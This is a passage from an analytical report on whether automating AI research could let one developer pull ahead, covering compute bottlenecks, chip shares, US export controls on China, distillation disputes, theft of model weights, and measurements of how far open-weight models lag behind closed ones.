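| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | None |

Estimates from other industries imply that AI research could reach at most between about 2 and 100 times its current speed. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would cap AI research at about six times its current speed. Davidson doubts that we can infer much about AI from such estimates, because the ratio of labour to capital in those studies typically varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them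 smarter or faster.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to measure how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

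But experiments can get more expensive even as compute gets cheaper. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with research depending on how many of these large experiments a company can afford. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

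If the elasticity is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough, software progress could accelerate by itself on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if it would also do so with a fixed team of human researchers, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They don't claim to know which version is right. They had better data for the first, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the result. They had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Some of the wage data came from job advertisements and salary websites,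 and the headcounts included staff who did no research.

Compute could weaken the feedback even if the elasticity were exactly 1 and there were no ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a model in which compute contributes two-thirds of research and labour one-third. Automation adds only labour, so the relevant returns are about a third as high, and the ratio *r* from the earlier estimates would have to be above 3 instead of above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

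### Can automated researchers get by with less compute?

Researchers can save compute by testing ideas on smaller models and predicting how they would work in larger ones. Davidson points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments close to full size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a reasonable argument from history, but small experiments can mislead. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ideas can also look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Ho thinks that training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, although it works very well with larger models.

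Better researchers could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Anthropic's test of Claude's judgement is somewhat more direct evidence. Claude often suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken, but the test didn't measure how much compute the better choices would have saved.

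If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Developers have tested this more than the other two replies, with very uneven results. Claude made Anthropic's small test program run 52 times as fast, but when Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to improve its algorithms, the training time of a large language model fell by only 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Efficiency also doesn't help with experiments close to full size if the company uses the same gains to build a more capable frontier model, because each experiment still takes the same share of its chips.

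Some ways to improve AI may not need large experiments, such as collecting better data or building better software around a finished model. A bottleneck would have to block all of these routes to stop progress. Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which means scarce compute slows research little at first but a great deal later. With 100 times the labour, research is six to ten times as fast, but with a million times the labour it could be anywhere from 24 to 1,000 times as fast.

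Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still puts the chance at roughly 15%, so they disagree less about the outcome than their arguments suggest. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that AI companies test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.

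### New algorithms help large developers more

An earlier analysis had estimated that algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of past efficiency gains by changing one part of a small model at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested increased efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still left the total below 100-fold.

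The figures Ho cited for the transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs come from their experiments. When extended to 2023 levels of compute, the results imply that switching to transformers made training 352 times as efficient. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data multiplied this by 3.7. All the other changes they counted multiplied it by only about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,400. In training runs about a million times smaller, the total was about 20.

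If the gains grew evenly between those two sizes, they rose about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a leader has ten times the compute of a follower and both switch from the old methods to the new ones on the same day. The leader's advantage then grows from 10-fold to about 23-fold, measured by the compute the old methods would have needed to get the same results, even though the follower has copied all the new methods.

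A small developer may also fail to notice a good idea. If an algorithm helps only in large training runs, a developer that can't run large tests has little reason to pursue it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some useful algorithms would even make small models worse. Automated researchers would have the same difficulty if they relied on small experiments, no matter how many there were.

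The evidence for this comes from very small models, the largest with 29 million weights. The results are extrapolated to the frontier across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test differences in training data, and they left out progress since 2023, including reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year to early 2026 although training compute grew little, which suggests that better data contributed a lot. If data are the main source of progress, a developer with fewer chips may be at less of a disadvantage than these results imply.

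### How much compute do experiments use?

OpenAI isn't the only developer whose final training runs take up a small part of its research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
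|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because failed jobs and bug fixes leave chips idle more often during experiments.

Followers that skip experiments by copying the leader should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but about 40% of its final training compute went to a single video model. Without its video models, its share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's. So these two followers still ran many experiments of their own. MiniMax's whole research budget was also less than a third of what OpenAI spent on final training runs alone, so MiniMax couldn't have repeated those runs at full size even with perfect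 knowledge of OpenAI's methods.

### A lead in automation or a lead in chips

A compute bottleneck slows the leader, but it doesn't necessarily help the leader's rivals. Suppose a large developer has four times as many chips as a small one, and full automation gives each of them 1,000 times as much labour per chip as the small developer has with its human staff. Their research speeds, relative to the small developer's before automation, follow from the same formula.

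| Developer | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, human researchers | 1 | 1 |
| Large, human researchers | 2 | 1.8 |
| Small, automated | 32 | 4.9 |
| Large, automated | 126 | 19 |

If only the small developer automates, it works 16 times as fast as its larger rival at an elasticity of 1, but less than three times as fast at an elasticity of 0.71, so the bottleneck removes most of the benefit of automating first. Once the large developer automates too, it works four times as fast as the small one at either elasticity.

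The small developer might hope to stay ahead by using its head start to build better AI. Making its automated researchers ten times as efficient, so that the same chips did ten times the work, would speed up its research 3.2-fold if the elasticity were 1. This would nearly make up for its shortage of chips. With an elasticity of 0.71, its research would speed up by only about 10%. (The calculation leaves out any savings on the experiments themselves.)

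A compute bottleneck therefore shrinks a lead that comes only from automation but protects one that comes from having more chips. The developer with the most chips would accelerate less, but rivals would find it much harder to overtake that developer with better ideas or better AI.

### The leading American developers

No American developer has a dominant share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these companies used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

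| Developer | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If a developer has to quadruple its compute to double its research speed, as Gan assumes, this would have made OpenAI's research about 20% faster, provided that both companies used the same share of their compute for research. Their shares may have differed, however. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. A company with fewer customers could use a larger share for research and cancel out a difference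 of this size.

The ranking can also change within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Some forecasters expect both companies to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic has grown partly by renting chips from a competitor. It agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A developer with popular products can therefore increase its own share of compute while reducing a rival's.

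OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly five million H100 equivalents, and around half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. If compute became the main limit on automated research, Google could in principle move much of that cloud compute to DeepMind as customer contracts ended. The amounts of compute that developers use today may therefore understate how large the gap between them could become.

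OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they can still expand faster than the industry as a whole. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. Their compute could then grow only as fast as chip production did. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the possible effects of such a slowdown, assuming that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew half as fast, task length would too. Successful automation might break that relationship, but it might not if experiments are a bottleneck.

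### China and export controls

The difference between American and Chinese developers is much larger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. China's total at the end of 2025 was about two million H100 equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used.

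On Gan's assumption, a developer with ten times the compute does research about three times as fast. Followers can offset part of this disadvantage by copying the leader's methods and distilling its models, but Epoch AI doubts that this can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It also expects automation to increase followers' disadvantage, because companies with more chips can run more of the best automated researchers. The capability gap could then widen even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

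Having fewer chips is a disadvantage even if experimental compute isn't a bottleneck. If labour could easily replace that compute, a developer with a tenth of the chips could still run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. A bottleneck would also stop a Chinese developer from making up for its lack of chips by inventing a better AI researcher first.

American export controls help keep the difference large. The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China in October 2023 and restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei then became the largest source of AI compute in China, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Without foreign supplies of the fast memory that AI chips need, that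 share could fall to about 1% by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply that year, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7% as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 in early 2028. OpenAI was already using 12 times that many at the end of 2025.

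The controls have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies could also legally use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports to overseas data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

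The American government has also allowed some exports. In 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that a senior official pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. China also had reservations about the imports. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 of the chips by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's permission to import them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by 18 November, despite having American approval.

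Loosening export controls could quickly narrow the compute gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the years after that, when China may make better chips of its own.

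If an American developer automated its research during those two or three years, export controls would leave its Chinese rivals with far fewer chips to respond with. The controls don't restrict its American rivals, which would have nearly as many chips as it did. To pull ahead of them, it would have to keep its discoveries secret or buy a much larger share of the world's compute.

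## Would the leader's discoveries still leak?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others, first on a blog in 2008 and then in person in 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability", by which he meant that one system would outgrow everything around it within weeks or even hours. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky contrasted such a system with Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing. Engelbart used the tools he invented, but they didn't speed up his inventing enough to start a chain reaction.

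Hanson expected useful insights to spread among many projects. In his account, developers of a new technology start with many incompatible designs, then settle on a common one and compete over small variations. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements. He distinguished a system's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge inside it. If AI improved mostly by accumulating content, and common standards let developers share it, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Deep architectural insights could change this, but Hanson thought it would take a lot of them. Even twenty in a row that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it only about a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough.

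Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could trade content. He thought two systems that had each learned what an apple was would store the idea in different internal forms, so learning it independently would be easier than importing it from the other system. In 2011, he compared AI projects to species, which share genes only with their own kind. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view as being that a self-improving AI would grow mostly by internal means and need little from the rest of the world.

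Hanson was closer to the truth about sharing. Most language models now use versions of the same basic design, and distillation can move skills even between models with different internals, because both read and write ordinary text. But a developer can stop sharing, and Hanson's account of human history shows why that matters. He estimated that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over new land and half from their neighbours copying them. The first humans displaced their relatives far more completely, which he attributed to the groups' limited ability to share technology. A modern leader's discoveries could reach its rivals by several routes, some much easier to close than others.

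### Publication, staff moves and talk

Rivals can learn an idea from a published paper the day it appears. Epoch AI points out that large companies still follow the academic literature, so publication helps leaders as well as followers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals get the model itself. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

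Publication is also the easiest route to close, since a company can simply stop publishing. Companies have moved both toward and away from openness. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 Meta seemed to be backing away from releasing its best ones. The Chinese company Baidu had committed to closed models, then released one openly after DeepSeek's success with R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers.

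Employees who change jobs take skills with them, including a sense of which ideas failed and which details mattered. Friends at different companies can pass on an idea even sooner by talking. Epoch AI considers both routes plausible but doesn't measure either. It also doubts that these routes favour followers much, because people move both ways. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, but many others leave universities for the companies with the most chips. Those companies can also pay to keep people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

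### Knowing that it works

Sometimes the most useful thing a rival can learn is that a result is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954 and other runners soon did the same. A company that knows an approach works can put far more people and chips into it than it would risk on a guess.

Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite little public information about how to do it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several developers followed within months. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

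Leakage may explain less of how quickly rivals followed o1 than it seems to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every major developer was already publishing research on letting models think for longer by mid-2024. Some developers might have released rivals to o1 a few months later even if they had never seen it.

Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in three periods of language model development, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agents. One company jumps ahead and sells its model widely, then rivals identify the key advance, reproduce it and close the gap. Open models closed the gap faster each time. However, the comparison rests on benchmark scores, which show when a rival caught up but not whether it did so through copying, distillation or independent discovery.

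A product on the market shows rivals not only that it works but also what it does well, how much it costs and how fast it runs. Epoch AI, for example, infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Rivals can also copy the software around a model. Cloutier and colleagues credit much of Anthropic's success with agents to Claude Code, whose features anyone with an account can study.

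A rival would still need time to catch up. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

### What distillation can pass on

Distillation lets a follower copy a skill without learning how the leader taught it to its model. The follower only needs to know what a good solution looks like, and it can start as soon as the leader's product goes on sale.

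A rival can't see everything, however. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next piece of text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so rivals have to train on the finished answers.

Finished answers can still be very useful. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

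| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. A follower could therefore score close to the leader on one benchmark and far behind on another.

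Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad capabilities with several times less compute, though it calls the evidence patchy. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of the reason.

Much of what distillation can't supply may come from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A follower still has to build those problems and pay for the training. The essay also argues that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write the data they now distil, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and easier.

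### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Just Security reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, saying they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Anthropic argued that distillation let competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

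In September the American government took up the accusation in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They also say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi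 K3.

Those quantities are large enough to matter, since Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens can be enough to distil R1's reasoning into another model. But the agencies also called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and their evidence for this is weaker. They inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which can't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both came out months after the first version of R1, so distilling them can't explain the success that made DeepSeek famous.

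China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

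The two governments had already discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, says Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

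Reuters also reported disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and at least the official had a policy to defend.

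Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation is widespread. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer indefinitely. The university researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

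A better test is what happens when distillation gets harder. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. This suggests that Z.AI depended on the outputs of American models, but it is one anonymous account of one model, and the chip restrictions make the effect of the safeguards hard to isolate. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that November, which it says performs as well as models about three or more times its size.

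The dispute concerns companies that have far fewer chips than the American leaders, so it provides little evidence about leakage between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three have less need to save compute, and their researchers are more likely to move from one to another.

### Theft

A thief could take anything from a description of one method to the weights of a finished model. Copying the weights wouldn't take long. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 has about three trillion weights. If each took up one byte, the model would fill three terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transmit in less than seven hours. Getting access and avoiding detection during the transfer would be harder.

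In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. But Meta had already sent those weights outside the company, so the leak is weak evidence about how well developers protect weights that never leave their own data centres.

Someone who stole a model wouldn't necessarily get the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments, so they might not be able to build the next one. But they could run the model without restrictions, retrain it and see the probabilities that a commercial service hides, which would remove most of the limits on distillation.

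Stealing a model that could do AI research would also give the follower a research workforce, which could speed up its own progress as well as close the existing gap. In the imitation model, a follower that automates after the leader cuts the steady gap from 2.75 years of progress at the old rate to 1.25. A thief would need enough chips to get the same benefit. The stolen copy would also go out of date as the leader trained better models, perhaps within weeks if progress were fast enough. These effects are conjecture, because nobody has yet stolen a model that could run a research programme by itself.

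### Fewer people, smaller discoveries

Automation could mean that rivals learn less from hiring the leader's staff or talking to them. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop expected highly automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and understand, and to leave people less time to review its output. They were worried about oversight, but the same change could also reduce leaks, because engineers can't explain a method to a new employer if they never understood it.

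In late 2026, this was still a prediction. People at OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of the research ideas, so they presumably still knew the most important ones. Automation could also increase the damage a single employee could do, because someone who can ask an AI system to summarise everything the company has learned could take away more than any one researcher used to know.

How much a rival gains from leaks also depends on the size of the discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the historical efficiency gains they could explain to the transformer, a single invention that Google published in 2017. Automated researchers might instead find thousands of small improvements. Suppose a leader becomes ten times as efficient. If the whole gain comes from one idea, a rival that hears about it can get all of it. If it comes from 231 separate improvements of 1% each, a rival that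 learns one in ten of them gains only about 26%. The small improvements would be hard to notice from outside, and researchers would have little reason to mention most of them to friends.

Attempts to automate AI research have so far brought mostly minor improvements, which gives this picture some support. But if small improvements are plentiful and AI can find them, a rival with similar chips and AI could find its own and wouldn't need the leader's.

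### If the best models are never sold

If a company kept its best model for internal use, as many researchers expect, rivals could not distill it or study it as a product. They might not even learn that it existed. Toner and colleagues describe how a huge acceleration could happen secretly inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world. Until then, rivals would not have a demonstration that such systems were possible.

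Selling a weaker model would only partly reopen these routes. A rival could distil it, but would mostly learn what the weaker model could do. Followers could also keep learning from one another. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the best open-weight models are now good enough for developers to distil instead of Claude or GPT, and may be easier to distil because people can modify them. This makes it harder for American companies to stop distillation in general, but it wouldn't help anyone catch up with a leader whose private model was far better than every open one.

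Z.AI's delay is early evidence that a leader can also restrict distillation while its model is still on sale. The three agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful. The six companies already check the quality of what they collect so they can detect such countermeasures.

### Automated copying

Followers can automate too. The clearest evidence is Reuters' finding that Chinese companies had developed software to automate distillation. The three agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its internal software.

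Whether AI could reconstruct a secret method is much less certain. It might collect clues from a product's speed, price and behaviour, combine them with published papers, and propose many ways the leader could have done it. The follower would still have to choose among the proposals, which takes experiments and a kind of judgement that present systems are weaker at. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips might have the right explanation among its proposals on the first day but need months to identify it.

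Even if AI could identify every one of the leader's methods immediately, a follower would still need time to train a model using them. If automation made the leader's research five times as fast but a large training run still took three months, the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in 15 months before the follower's run finished.

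## What does the fast following of 2023 to 2026 show?

Rivals have usually taken between two and ten months to match the best public AI models, depending on who measures and how. If automated research had already given one developer a compounding lead, this lag would be growing, or the same lag would mean a larger gap in capability. The public record doesn't clearly show either.

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than the American leaders, so these figures mainly show how closely a developer can follow with much less compute.

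### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it had found a gap of three months, or about 7 points. The uncertainty range for a single model's score is about ten points wide, so this small increase could easily be noise. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, an 8-point gap is equivalent to about 3.4 times as much training compute.

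The lag looks longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the cybersecurity lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, before it narrowed to the four to seven months that AISI measured.

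*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon rents chips to leading American developers and still trailed Moonshot by almost three months, so access to chips doesn't by itself make a company a fast follower.

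### First place in autumn 2026

A compounding lead should appear first as one leading closed developer pulling away from the others. Artificial Analysis ranks these developers' models on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. On 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). By 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although only selected users could try the model.

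Anthropic led again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and so about 3 points behind Fable 5.2.

A 3-point lead is small compared with the gain from letting a model work longer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, the most of the 73 models Artificial Analysis compared. Part of Anthropic's lead may come from using more compute per answer.

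Which model ranks first also depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where users vote between answers from anonymous models, Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Its lead over Google's older Gemini 4 Argon was too small to distinguish the two.

Google's recovery shows that trends drawn from public releases can badly mislead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) drew trend lines in summer 2026 and concluded that Google had fallen behind Chinese developers and would probably stay behind. But Google hadn't released a new model above its cheaper Flash range since February. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon, released on 30 September, scored 23 points more than the February model and matched GPT-6 Astra. Google had presumably been improving its models throughout those seven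 months, but outsiders couldn't see the progress until Argon's release.

### Why the figures differ

Moonshot announced an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Estimates of its lag range from about one month to six.

| Yardstick | Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest closed models (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months |
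| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model with an equal or higher score (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| ECI | Nearest closed models (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI | Trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |

Part of the difference comes from the method. Two models rarely have the same score, so scaling01 finds the closed models just above and just below Kimi K3 and uses their release dates to bound its lag. The trend-line method fits one curve to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, then measures the time between them. A curve smooths out sudden jumps, so this method would overstate Kimi K3's lag if the model was a real jump above the Chinese trend.

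The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days without any change in either company's models. An average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, includes this waiting time, so it will usually be longer than a lag measured on release day.

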